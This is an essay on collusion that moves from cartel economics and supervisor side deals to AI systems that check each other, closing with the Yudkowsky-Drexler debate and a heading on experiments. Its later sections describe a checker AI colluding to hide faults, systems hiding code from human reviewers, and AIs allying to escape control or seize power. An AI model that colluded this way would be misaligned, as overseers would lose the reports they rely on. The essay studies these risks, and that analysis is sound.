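Price cuts offered to many buyers are hard to hide. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about each cut, a seller that offers cuts to 100 buyers has a 63 percent chance of being discovered, and one that offers them to 1,000 buyers is almost certain to be. Stigler concluded that cartels would often work against small buyers but fail against large ones, whose business a seller can win with one secret offer. He made an exception for governments, which often open sealed bids in public and announce who offered what. He called this "the ideal instrument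 for the detection of price-cutting".

Even then, the bidders learn about a betrayal only after someone has won the contract. In an open ascending auction, they can see a rival break the agreement and immediately bid against that rival, so L is close to 0. Idowu and colleagues report that competition practitioners often recommend sealed bids for this reason.

Stigler also calculated what sellers gain by pooling their records. In one case, ten sellers shared 100 customers, each with a 90 percent chance of staying with its usual seller. If every seller watched only its own customers, a cheat could raise its sales by about 50 percent without arousing suspicion. If the nine others pooled what they knew, the cheat could raise its sales by only about 29 percent. One weakness of pooling is that the cheat may be among the sellers contributing records. Stigler tested his theory on data such as steel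 prices and advertising rates, and admitted that they gave it no strong support.

Sellers who cannot tell cheating from bad luck will sometimes punish each other when nobody has cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, for a fixed time they all produce as much as they would without an agreement, and then they go back to restricting output.

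In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and all the firms know it. Every price war starts because demand was weak. The firms must fight it anyway, because if low prices went unpunished, each firm would overproduce and blame the market. So occasional price collapses don't show that the firms have failed to collude.

The customers gain from these mistakes. Suppose each High round in the sellers' market has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, which sets off two rounds of Low. Price wars are then ten High rounds apart on average, so each seller earns an average of 7.5 a round instead of 8, and the customers' surplus averages 17.5 instead of 16. If real betrayals always set off the alarm, patient sellers will keep to this arrangement. Better information would end the false alarms and cost the customers 1.5 a round.

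### Algorithms that rivals can decode

*Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) combines code reading with repeated dealings. In its model, two identical firms each commit to a pricing algorithm that reacts to past prices. Each firm gets chances at random times to replace its algorithm, knowing which one its rival is running.

He introduces the idea with two firms that sell for two days. Each earns 2 a day if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. A firm that undercuts alone earns 3, and the other earns nothing. Suppose the first firm's algorithm charges the low price on day one and copies the second firm's day-one price on day two. The second firm reads this algorithm and has a chance to replace its own. If it charges the low price on both days, it earns 2. If it charges the high price on day one, it earns nothing that day, but the first firm's algorithm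 will charge the high price on day two, and the second firm can undercut it and earn 3. So the second firm charges the high price on day one if the chance of the first firm changing its algorithm overnight is less than one in four.

In the full model, customers keep arriving. If they arrive often enough and the firms revise their algorithms rarely enough, joint profits are almost certain to stay close to a monopolist's once both firms have had a chance to revise. This result is much stronger than a folk theorem because it covers every equilibrium of the model, so an outcome like Both Low cannot last. In the words of his abstract, pricing algorithms "not only facilitate collusion but inevitably lead to it". An algorithm that a rival can read and that will not change soon works as a standing offer to raise prices together.

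Critics have focused on the words "will not change soon". According to *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a study of pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error, the result depends crucially on firms being able to decode algorithms that stay unchanged in the meantime, and its practical relevance is controversial. The objection is serious for AI systems that their owners can update at any time, because a firm learns little from decoding a program if its rival replaces it the next day. The model fits better where changes are slow or public, for instance where a firm publishes its code and must announce revisions in advance.

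### Why some cartels keep their members in the dark

In all these models, sellers do better the more they know. But information can also help a seller choose the most profitable time to betray the others.

Suppose demand in the sellers' market doubles in half of all rounds, at random, and retaliation starts after one round. All profits double in a boom, so undercutting gains 4 instead of 2. If the sellers can't see booms coming, undercutting gains 3 on average and then costs an average of 4.5 a round, so they can keep charging High when δ is at least 0.4, as before. If they can see booms coming, a seller can wait for one to undercut. It then gains 4, while the later cost still averages 4.5 a round, so δ must be at least 0.47. Two sellers with a δ of 0.45 can therefore charge High in every round only if neither can see booms coming.

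Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, proved that information about the members' own past prices and sales can do the same damage. They studied cartels that divide up the market, with each firm keeping to the home market where its costs are lowest. A firm notices when another firm sells in its home market, so it needs no shared data to detect a violation. In their model, it also doesn't need to know about demand elsewhere to set the best price at home. Information about the other members therefore only shows a firm where breaking the agreement would be most profitable. Under these assumptions, the more precisely the members observe each other, the more patient they must be for the agreement to last.

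One of their examples, with ten firms, shows how large the effect can be. Customers in a strong market buy 4 units minus the price, and customers in a weak market buy 3 minus the price. Production costs nothing at home and 1 per unit elsewhere. When demand rarely changes, the home firms charge about 2 in strong markets and 1.50 in weak ones. Consider a firm that plans to invade a market without knowing which kind it is:

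- If it charges just under 1.50, it wins the market either way. It sells 2 units on average at a profit of 0.50 each, and so earns 1.
- If it charges just under 2, it wins only if the market is strong. It then sells 2 units at a profit of 1 each, which again makes an average of 1.
- If it could see which markets were strong, it would charge the right price in each and earn 1.375 on average.

With these numbers, the agreement needs a δ of about 0.82 if the firms see only the industry's total sales, and about 0.85 if they see everyone's prices and sales.

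When a firm receives information privately, nobody can stop it from using that information to plan how to cheat on the cartel, so an agreement to ignore the information would not work. Earlier models implied that such an agreement could work, because in them firms act only on signals that all of them can see. In those models, better signals never lower the profits that firms can sustain.

Sugaya and Wolitzky call their conditions "quite special" and show what happens when some of them fail. If raids sometimes go unnoticed, information again helps the firms detect them, and the cartel can do best with a middle level of it. That level is lower when demand is more persistent, because the firms can then learn more from old figures about where to raid now. If the firms need information about demand to set their own prices, more patient cartels do better with more of it. Transparency can hurt a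 cartel even when demand and costs never change, but their proof covers only values of δ between 0.148 and 0.149.

Several real cartels did hide members' individual sales figures from one another. In the isostatic graphite cartel, members passed around a calculator and each secretly entered its own sales, so that only the total was visible. Plasterboard, copper tube and polyethylene producers gave their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. These cartels were plainly illegal, so wanting to comply with the law doesn't easily explain the secrecy. Sugaya and Wolitzky offer their theory as one possible explanation, but found only a weak statistical link between dividing up markets and sharing coarse data. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2021), in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, describe a more direct case. Whenever a ring of bidders feared that one of the members who were supposed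 to lose might defect, it hid the planned winning bid from them. A defector then had to guess how low to bid, and risked losing the contract anyway.

An algorithm could limit information in the same way. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies competing firms that rely on an intermediary to observe demand or costs. To maximise the firms' joint profit, the intermediary should reveal the exact state of the market when it is below some cutoff, and otherwise reveal only that it is above the cutoff. Some prices then exceed what a monopolist would charge. A lack of shared data is therefore poor evidence of innocence, though Wolitzky told MIT News that firms under investigation often cite it in their defence.

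Code reading removes the temptation to undercut that makes secrecy useful. If the two sellers' programs can read each other, knowing about a boom no longer helps a seller cheat, because the other seller charges Low in the same round and the cheater earns 10 when it could have earned 16. So secrecy protects an agreement only when members can see each other's circumstances but cannot respond at once to what the others do.

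### Harm without any agreement

Sharing information can also affect customers when the firms have no agreement to protect. Economists have studied firms that tell each other about demand or costs and then compete once, each for itself. The results vary, and an example with a single seller shows why. Suppose the seller has no costs, and the number of units customers buy is equally likely to be 4 minus the price or 8 minus the price.

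| What the seller chooses | Customers' surplus if it doesn't know demand | Customers' surplus if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 4.5 | 5 |
| Price | 6.5 | 5 |

A seller gains from knowing how strong demand is, whether it chooses its quantity in advance or its price. When it knows that demand is strong, a seller that chooses its quantity will bring more goods to market, which benefits customers. A seller that chooses its price will raise it instead, and customers will lose the bargains they would have had.

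In markets where firms choose quantities, information about costs tends to make total output and prices steadier. For the same average price, steadier prices leave customers worse off, because they buy more when the price is low and so gain more from a price cut than they lose from an equal rise. In the sellers' market, a margin that alternates between 1 and 2 gives customers an average surplus of 20.5, while a constant margin of 1.5 gives them 20.25. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) credits this argument to Carl Shapiro's work of 1986, and cites papers by Xavier Vives (1984) and Michael Raith (1996) on how the effects depend on what firms choose, what they are uncertain about and who knows what. Overgaard and Møllgaard add that the results also depend on whether a change in demand or costs affects all firms or only one. They doubt that a competition authority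 would usually know enough to apply these results.

When customers lose in these models, the firms are still competing as they were meant to, but with better information. Because the firms haven't colluded, safeguards that look for an agreement would miss this kind of harm.

### Which information helps an agreement

The same fact can help a cartel detect cheating and help a member plan it.

| What becomes known | How it supports an agreement | How it weakens one |
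|---|---|---|
| A rival's recent prices or sales | Exposes undercutting sooner | Shows where a raid would pay |
| A rival's planned price | Helps sellers settle on a common price | Shows exactly what to undercut |
| Total industry sales | Can show that somebody has cheated | Reveals little about any one target |
| The state of demand | Separates a slump from a betrayal | Shows when cheating pays best |
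| Prices, to the buyers | Makes competition after a breakdown harsher, so retaliation hurts more | Lets a price cut win more customers |

Sellers who want to reach High must settle on it together, since it is only one of many stable outcomes. Knowing a rival's planned price helps them do this more than records of past conduct do. Overgaard and Møllgaard therefore distinguish talk about future intentions, which helps sellers reach an agreement, from information about past behaviour, which helps them police it.

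Whether data on rivals' recent prices help or hurt a cartel depends largely on what its members would notice without them. Where rivals sell to the same customers and could cut prices secretly, as in Stigler's model, the data mostly help. Where members have divided the market and can already see any intruder, the data may do more to tempt them to break the agreement than to help them enforce it. Even total sales figures can reveal a rival's sales, since in a market with two sellers, either one can subtract its own sales from the total. The OECD cites a 2020 model by Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna in which total sales alone can support almost perfect collusion, if firms can infer enough from them about each other's conduct.

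Whether better-informed buyers help or hurt a cartel depends on the market. If buyers can't see a price cut, it wins no new customers, so cartel members have little reason to cheat. If buyers can easily compare prices, cheating is more profitable, but members also have more to lose if the agreement collapses, because the competition that follows would be fiercer.

Old figures are of little use for policing a cartel, because a firm that cheats has already taken its profit by the time they arrive. The OECD points out that firms once relied on trade association reports that were weeks or months old, and that automated tools have cut this delay to minutes. For prices posted online, this brings L close to 0 even if no one reads any code. These tools do not expose a discount that a seller offers privately to one large buyer.

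## When the outsider is the person the systems work for

A company that uses two AI agents can end up in the same position as a cartel's customers. It may rely on one agent to do a job and the other to check the result. The two may then make a side deal, an agreement that the company did not authorise and does not see. Economists developed the theory of such deals with foremen, auditors and regulators in mind.

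### The engineer and the worker

Early models of supervision were about how hard supervisors would work. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes a 1978 model in which supervisors honestly report whatever they find. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that preceded Tirole's 1986 article, dropped that assumption. In its example, a production engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. The owner can't observe quality, and knows only that the worker delivered the pieces and what the engineer reported.

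If the owner can see every payment between the two, the owner can solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage, so that lying gains the engineer nothing, and cutting the worker's pay for each reported fault. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, each reported fault costs the pair money, so the engineer reports none and they share what they save. The owner learns nothing and might as well not hire an engineer.

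Tirole noted that this extreme result holds only because the owner never learns the quality of the pieces. If a later outcome reveals it, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to that outcome. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added deals in which the worker pays the supervisor not to look at all.

The secret reward is seldom money, because a payment would be evidence of the deal. Tirole's examples include workers who spare their foreman strikes and complaints, and defence contractors who hire the civil servants they dealt with. No court would enforce such a bargain, so it usually depends on a long relationship. It also works because the worker knows roughly what the engineer must have found and can tell whether the engineer kept the bargain, while the owner can't tell whether the engineer has been loyal. Tirole's evidence that this happens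 is mostly anecdotal, though he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers.

### What the two don't know about each other

In Tirole's example, the engineer and the worker easily agree on terms. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) studies agents who can talk and make deals but keep some facts private. A small example shows why these private facts matter to the principal.

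Suppose a checker has found a fault in a maker's work. The checker's silence is worth either 4 or 10 to the maker, depending on how much the maker stands to lose. The checker loses either 3 or 9 by staying silent, through missed rewards and the risk of exposure. All four combinations are equally likely, and each agent knows only its own number.

| Silence is worth to the maker | Silence costs the checker | Joint gain from a deal |
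|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | none |

If both agents could see both numbers, they would make a deal in three cases out of four, and the company would hear about only 25 percent of faults. The pair would gain an average of 2.25 per fault from these deals.

But each agent can profit by bluffing. A maker with 10 at stake can pretend to have 4. If the pair makes every worthwhile deal, this maker still gets a deal half of the time, when the checker's cost is 3, and pays at most 4 on average for something worth 10. So it will bluff unless honesty gains it at least 3 on average. Similarly, a checker whose cost is 3 can pretend that it is 9, so it must also gain at least 3. The maker has 10 at stake half of the time, and the checker's cost is 3 half of the time, so keeping both honest takes 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 per fault, but the deals bring in only 2.25.

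No arrangement can close this gap without outside money, even one run by a go-between both agents trust. Under the best such arrangement, the agents always make the deal when the joint gain is 7, but only 70 percent of the time when it is 1. The company then learns of 40 percent of faults. The extra 15 percentage points come entirely from the agents' ignorance of each other. This example illustrates a general result. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can make it impossible for two parties to strike every bargain that would benefit both.

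This ignorance protects a principal more in some cases than in others. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, consider a government that must decide how large a public project to build and how much to tax the two people who will use it. Each user privately places a high or low value on the project. The users can coordinate their answers to the government, but they can't prove their valuations to each other.

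The users' collusion harms the government if their two valuations are weakly related, but not if they are unrelated. Laffont and Martimort found that when the valuations are weakly related, the users' secrets hardly hinder their collusion. The limits on what the government can achieve are the same as if the users could share information credibly.

The users' secrets from each other matter most when their valuations are almost always the same. The government can then refuse to build anything if the two answers differ, and it loses little by this because honest users seldom give different answers. Two users whose valuations differ would like to hide it, but they must first be honest with each other, and a user with a high valuation has a reason to claim a low one inside the side deal too. Most users with high valuations are paired with each other, so they would lose more by preventing that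 lie than they would gain from getting the project built for the rare mixed pair. The government therefore does almost as well as if it knew everything.

Laffont and Martimort then let the users prove their valuations to each other and changed nothing else. The government now had to build the same project for a mixed pair as for a pair with two low valuations, and it lost much of the benefit of asking users for their valuations. This comparison is the part of the theory most relevant to AI systems that can read each other, because it isolates the effect of letting agents prove facts to each other.

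### Charging the agents a fixed price

A principal may not need its agents to distrust each other. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) describes a buyer who needs one job done by either of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only that supplier knows it. In an ordinary auction, the lower bidder gets the job and receives the amount of the higher bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, they can agree privately on who should win and have the other bid 1, so the buyer pays 1.

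In Che and Kim's remedy, the buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the supplier with the higher bid, which must then pay the other supplier its bid to do the job. The buyer pays 2/3 whatever the suppliers tell each other. The suppliers together bear the cost of the job and keep whatever they save on it. Che and Kim proved that some scheme of this kind works for a very wide range of contracts when the agents' private facts are unrelated. When the facts are related, such a scheme generally works with three or more agents but fails with two, which fits what Laffont and Martimort found.

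Che and Kim set out the scheme's conditions. The agents must not mind risk, must be able to pay when they lose, and must sign up before they can collude. If the two suppliers read each other's costs only after signing, the buyer is not harmed. If they could do so before signing, they would turn the job down whenever both costs were above 2/3, which happens one time in nine. A buyer who could not accept those refusals would have to offer 1, the price under collusion.

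The company with the maker and the checker could try something similar by charging the two jointly for every fault discovered later. This works only if faults are discovered and somebody can pay. An AI agent usually has no money of its own, so the charge would fall on the firm that supplied it.

### Agents who watch each other for the principal

In 1990 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, and separately Hal Varian, showed that a principal can gain from agents who watch each other. Suppose two agents share a job that always succeeds if both make an effort, succeeds half the time if only one does, and fails if neither does. Effort costs each agent 3. The company they work for sees only whether the job succeeded, and pays each agent a bonus if it did.

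If an agent expects the other to work, working too raises the chance of success from one half to one, so the agent needs a bonus of at least 6. If the agents can see each other's effort and each commits to working exactly when the other does, each compares a guaranteed bonus with none, and a bonus of 3 covers its effort. The company's bill falls from 12 to 6. The same kind of conditional commitment let two sellers hold the High price, but here it saves the company money.

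Lenders have tried to use what borrowers know about each other by making small groups jointly responsible for their loans. *Collusion and group lending with adverse selection* (2000) cites a finding by Laffont and N'Guessan that joint responsibility brings no improvement when the borrowers don't know each other and their risks are unrelated. The gain has to come from what the borrowers know and the lender doesn't.

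The two agents with the shared job earn their bonus by doing what the company wants, so anything that helps them keep an agreement also helps the company. The maker and the checker, however, gain by hiding something from the company. A principal can therefore try to arrange pay so that its agents profit together only when it profits too. This is hard to do for a checker, whose job is to report things the maker would rather hide. It is also hard to help agents enforce agreements to work hard without helping them enforce agreements to stay silent.

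### Secrets revealed only to a program that won't exploit them

Most work on programs that read each other assumes that the players know all the relevant facts. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this work to players with secrets. In its main example, adapted from earlier work on the causes of war, two countries dispute territory. The first offers a split, and if the second refuses, they fight. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is weak or strong. If it thinks a weak army is likely enough, it makes a low offer, which a strong opponent refuses, and they go to war.

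The second country could let in inspectors to prove its strength. But the inspectors would also learn where its defences are weak, and the first country would gain by attacking there. So a strong country keeps them out, and the war happens even though both sides would prefer a settlement.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a conditional disclosure device. Each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices, then decides what action to take and which of the other players may learn the player's private facts. The second country's device would reveal everything, but only to a device that is bound to offer an acceptable split and leave the weak point alone. Disclosures are verifiable, so a weak country can't pass itself off as strong.

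They proved a folk theorem for these devices. An outcome can be stable if it gives every player at least as much as that player could secure while the others punished it and hid their private facts from it. These outcomes include every efficient one, meaning every outcome in which no player could do better without another doing worse. Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can make commitments but can't prove facts. Her version also required that no player gain by lying about its private facts, a condition that verified disclosure makes unnecessary.

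DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that does the job of the device. It builds on Oesterheld's simulating program, and an opponent can exploit it slightly. Sharing source code may also reveal the secrets stored in it, so they suggest keeping the code for a system's strategy separate from the code that holds its private facts. They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the abilities their theory assumes, and that separately trained neural networks might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

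They aimed to prevent wars and failed bargains, and didn't consider a principal who benefits when a bargain fails. Together with Laffont and Martimort's work, their paper implies that a device that removes distrust between agents also removes a friction that can protect the person they work for, though neither paper draws this conclusion. If the maker and the checker can verify each other's numbers, they no longer have to give up anything to keep each other honest. They can make every worthwhile deal, and the share of faults the company hears about drops from 40 percent to 25 percent.

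Ordinary proof might be enough in a case this simple. A maker with only 4 at stake would gladly prove it, so a maker that stayed silent would reveal that it had 10. Conditional disclosure helps when the proof would expose something else, as the inspectors would expose the weak point. For instance, a maker's records might reveal other faults, and the maker would hesitate to show them to a checker that was free to report those faults too.

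### When one AI system checks another

The same reasoning applies when one AI system reviews another's work. A reviewer is useful only if it reports what it finds, and it may do so partly because it cannot easily make a deal with the system under review to stay quiet. Two copies of one model can probably hide less from each other than a foreman and a worker can. Better tools for verifying each other's commitments would make such deals easier still, even if people built the tools for good reasons, such as helping delivery robots or trading partners cooperate. Deals would remain somewhat difficult if neither system could get proof of what the other did, just as secret ballots deny vote buyers proof of how people voted.

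Organisations often keep relationships short to limit side deals. Tirole gave this as part of the reason they use outside consultants and mobile civil servants, and Idowu and colleagues describe agencies that rotate staff so that no overseer grows too close to an industry. Rotation should help less when the replacement is another copy of the same model, since the system under review can predict the new copy as well as the old one.

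All of this assumes that the checker gains something by keeping quiet. Otherwise it has no reason to, however well it can read the maker. The gain could come from the maker, but it could also come from training. If the developers rewarded both systems in training for getting tasks marked as complete, both would have been rewarded for the same silence, and neither would need anything from the other in return.

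## Would far more capable systems make agreements that leave people out?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, described two AI systems, a maker and a checker, both far more capable than any person. The maker designs microscopic machines and has a hidden goal of filling the universe with staples. The checker reviews the designs and has a hidden goal of filling it with paperclips. The maker commits itself to giving half of the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a strong reason to approve a design that will kill the people it works for.

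Yudkowsky thought that even twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and not with humanity. He defended this view later that year in an online exchange with Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, who thinks people can prevent such agreements.

Nobody has tested a group of systems like these, so this dispute rests on argument. OpenAI's agents coordinated attacks on a third party in 2026, but those agents all came from one company, while Yudkowsky was writing about systems whose goals conflict.

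### The argument from unequal legibility

Yudkowsky's argument runs as follows:

1. Very capable systems can get more by cooperating with each other than by betraying each other to people.
2. They can model each other's reasoning well enough to make this cooperation safe.
3. People can't reliably model the reasoning of such systems.
4. Only a party that can model the others can join the agreement.
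5. So the systems make an agreement that leaves people out.

Yudkowsky thought that systems could make deals without sharing any goals, as long as their goals are not exact opposites, because almost any two systems would then have something to gain. They also don't need to see each other's full code. Each could simulate the range of systems that the other might be, and cooperate if enough of those would cooperate too. Duclaux and colleagues later studied programs that decide in much this way under partial transparency, and the less cautious ones cooperated with very little information.

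The fourth premise follows from how conditional commitments work. A seller that can't read its rival's program has to choose a price without knowing what the rival will do, so the rival loses nothing by undercutting it. Yudkowsky thinks people would be in the same position. Their decisions couldn't depend on what a superintelligence was really going to do, so it would gain nothing by treating them well.

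He added that people who could model such systems would not need to play them off against each other. They could bargain with a single system, or build one they knew would cooperate.

Others reach the same conclusion from weaker assumptions. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that, to make such agreements, powerful systems need only communicate faster and more fully with each other than with people. It compares people to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The tribe meets each power occasionally, but the powers meet constantly, so they learn of the tribe's scheme and make each other better offers. A comment on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* also draws on the history of colonisation, and suggests that AI systems would probably manage a joint coup even if they coordinated no better than people do.

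These analogies only partly support the argument. European powers often divided other people's land among themselves, but they also kept going to war with each other.

### Drexler's reply

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people can readily avoid collusion among systems that answer questions, even superintelligent ones. He repeated the case in his 2022 exchange with Yudkowsky and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* in January 2025. In his proposal, several systems suggest answers or plans, others look for faults in them, and people choose. He listed the conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

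| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that must take part | Few | Many |
| If one system breaks ranks | The rest can carry on | The whole scheme fails |
| How alike the systems are | Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed roles |
| Communication | Free | Through a few limited channels |
| Dealings | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with little visible |
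| Knowledge of the situation | Everyone has it | Systems lack it |

The last four rows all limit how well the systems can predict each other, so Drexler is mainly attacking the second premise. He thinks developers would want many of these conditions anyway. For example, different systems produce better answers together, and a model that doesn't change from one task to the next gives more consistent results.

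Drexler also objected to the form of the argument. Yudkowsky's conclusion would rule out every arrangement of this kind, so one arrangement that works would refute it. Drexler said that dismissing such a promising approach requires "something like a theorem", and he endorsed AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's request for explicit assumptions. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect a formal proof. He said that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would certainly include one that betrayed the others, but he doubted that current training methods could find such a set in time.

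Drexler is right that nobody has shown collusion to be inevitable. But a safe arrangement is little help to developers who can't tell it apart from an unsafe one, because systems that colluded skillfully would look like systems that agreed because the answer was correct.

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how people could use them to stop somebody else from building stronger ones a few months later. Drexler proposed having them design and test defences, which people could build on a large scale before any dangerous system had comparable resources. Yudkowsky also saw a danger in having systems check each other for deception, because they would have to become good at thinking about other minds, which is the skill they would need to collude. He would rather build one system that thinks only about engineering, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to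 think about minds.

### How many different systems would there be?

How much it helps to have many systems depends on whether they choose independently. Suppose each of 20 systems has a 5 percent chance of reporting a plot. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one reports it is 64 percent. If all 20 are copies that always choose alike, the chance is still 5 percent.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects few independent minds among AI systems. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest models, "there's basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. If the earlier example had ten independent minds, the chance of a report would fall to 40 percent.

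In the 2022 exchange, Drexler agreed that copies need careful handling and said that people should count them as a single source for some purposes. He also suggested keeping copies from sharing new information or a common clock, and rerunning a copy from a saved state with something changed to see how it acts. Such reruns could make some lies too risky, because a system would lack information about which of its answers people were comparing.

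Adding more systems can make matters worse if a few of them can carry out a plot without the rest. One participant in the exchange pointed out that autocrats keep their inner circles small because a larger circle makes it easier for a rebel to find enough allies for a coup. Drexler's first condition therefore depends on his second, since more systems help when any one of them can stop a bad plan. One researcher accepted Drexler's case for large, carefully designed groups but agreed with Yudkowsky about two superintelligences with no such constraints, and thought the chance of collusion between them would approach certainty as they grew more capable.

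*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list, considers whether developers would take these precautions. It judges the burden manageable but compares it to that of computer security, which programmers tend to neglect until someone pressures them. It gives Drexler's ideas a 50 percent chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution.

### Do the systems want anything from each other?

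Drexler's more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes collusion as cooperation towards a "shared, improper goal", which opposed roles would prevent. But the staple maker and the paperclip checker share no such goal, only an interest in getting the design approved. Making the checker a critic removes that interest only if the checker really wants to find faults, and in Yudkowsky's example it only pretends to.

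Drexler doubts that capable systems must have hidden ambitions of this kind. He argues that developers optimise models to perform tasks, not to survive or gain power. A system whose only goal is to finish a review on time and within budget has no use for half of the universe. Yudkowsky assumes that very capable systems will have far-reaching goals that their developers did not choose. Much of the dispute depends on this difference, because systems without such goals would have little to offer each other. Even if Drexler is right about what developers can build, some developers may still want systems that pursue long-term goals. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* notes that he has said little about when people would want such agents.

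### Would rivals keep an agreement?

Another participant in the 2022 exchange argued that systems with far-reaching goals are natural enemies. Each would try to remake the world in its own way, so any alliance between them would last only until one was strong enough to overpower the other.

The reply was that two enemies can still prefer a deal to losing everything. Suppose two systems each value controlling the universe at 1 and any other outcome at 0. Suppose also that people will shut both down unless they work together. If they cooperate and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, while shutdown gives each 0. The deal would be worthless only if each system disliked the other's victory as much as it valued its own. Winning would be worth 1, losing to the other −1 and shutdown 0, so the coin toss would be worth 0, no more than shutdown.

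Even if the systems later fought each other, a short alliance between them could be disastrous for people, because it would have to last only until the systems were out of human control.

A better objection is that the systems might never agree on terms. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even agents that can make conditional commitments have an incentive to limit how far their decisions depend on each other's. If two systems each commit to taking at least 60 percent before looking at the other's commitment, they can't both get what they demand, however well they read each other afterwards. The systems could also fail to verify a deal. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* raises the possibility that a system could deceive the others about which code it is running. It also doubts that systems of roughly human ability would cooperate this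 closely, because developers would probably give little weight to how well the systems model others.

### How well people would need to read a system

People deal with each other all the time without reading each other's minds. They may not need to read a superintelligence perfectly either, as long as it expects them to notice some of its betrayals.

Suppose a system promises people half of everything it gains if they release it from their control. They release it with probability p if it means to keep the promise and q if it doesn't. Once released, it can do as it likes. Keeping the promise is worth p/2 to the system and breaking it is worth q, so the system does better by being honest only if people release dishonest systems less than half as often as honest ones. If they ask for a share s instead of half, the condition becomes

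q < (1 − s)p.

People who ask for less can therefore rely on weaker evidence. If they want only 1 percent, they need to release dishonest systems just over 1 percent less often than honest ones. But if people can't tell the two apart, q equals p, and the system gains by breaking even the smallest promise. People would then be relying on its goodwill, which would give it no reason to be honest. A very capable system would also try to look honest, which would push q up towards p.

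Drexler proposes that people read AI systems' plans instead of their minds. The systems would write out their plans in a form people can interpret, and competing AI advisers would explain the problems with each plan. This is easier than predicting a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky doubts it is enough. He argued that people want such a system's help because it knows things they don't, so they can't foresee all the effects of its plans. The staple maker could even hide in its design the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the maker and the checker. The checker would find and understand the code, but the human reviewers would miss it.

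### What people could offer

In a later online discussion of AI takeover, one participant asked why systems would make deals only with each other when any of them could report the rest to people for a reward. People also have courts and contracts, which they intend to keep using. A system that plans to overthrow the law can't rely on these, and its lies to people give its partners reason to doubt its promises.

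Another participant agreed that people should offer such deals but didn't expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. People probably wouldn't offer a large share of future resources, and they might be unable to judge which system was telling the truth. The systems could also arrange to have some power over each other afterwards, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. Both participants thought a modest reward might be enough for a system that is easily satisfied, and a few people could offer that without everyone else's consent.

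People may benefit from making themselves easier to predict. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* gives the example of the Amish, who negotiate lower medical fees because doctors can trust them not to sue. Anyone who did sue would have to leave the community. But the Amish can also predict roughly what the doctors will do.

### Joining through an AI delegate

If people can't read the other systems, perhaps an AI system they trust could do it for them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for deal-making and decision advice before AI progress speeds up sharply. An AI delegate would go beyond advice by reading the other systems, negotiating for people and refusing agreements that left them out.

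Yudkowsky's remark about bargaining with a single system applies here too, since people who could build a delegate they trusted completely would already have solved most of the problem. An untrustworthy delegate could make a side deal with the systems it was meant to read, as Tirole's engineer did with the worker. A weaker or more specialised system might be easier to trust, but it might not understand the strongest systems well enough to represent anyone.

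Proofs could narrow this gap, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The other systems could prove that their programs would keep an agreement, and a simple delegate could check the proofs. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI to produce more and more software together with proofs that it works. But someone first has to state exactly what the proof should establish. This is feasible for a term such as "transfer this payment on this date", but nobody knows how to write "leave people in control of their future" precisely enough for a proof.

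Even a perfect delegate would need the other systems to let it take part in their negotiations. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that they would have no reason to, since every additional party leaves less for the rest. But they would have a reason while people could still shut them down or reward one of them for exposing the others. People would therefore have to get their delegate into the negotiations before they lost control of the computers that run the systems.

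## Experiments on whether today's models can read one another and act on it

Yudkowsky and Drexler argued about superintelligences, but researchers have tested whether ordinary language models can predict each other and how they use that ability. In these experiments, a model may see another player's source code, a score for how similar the two are, a contract, or a record of past choices. Other researchers have trained models to read another model's activations.

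### Predicting a program from its code

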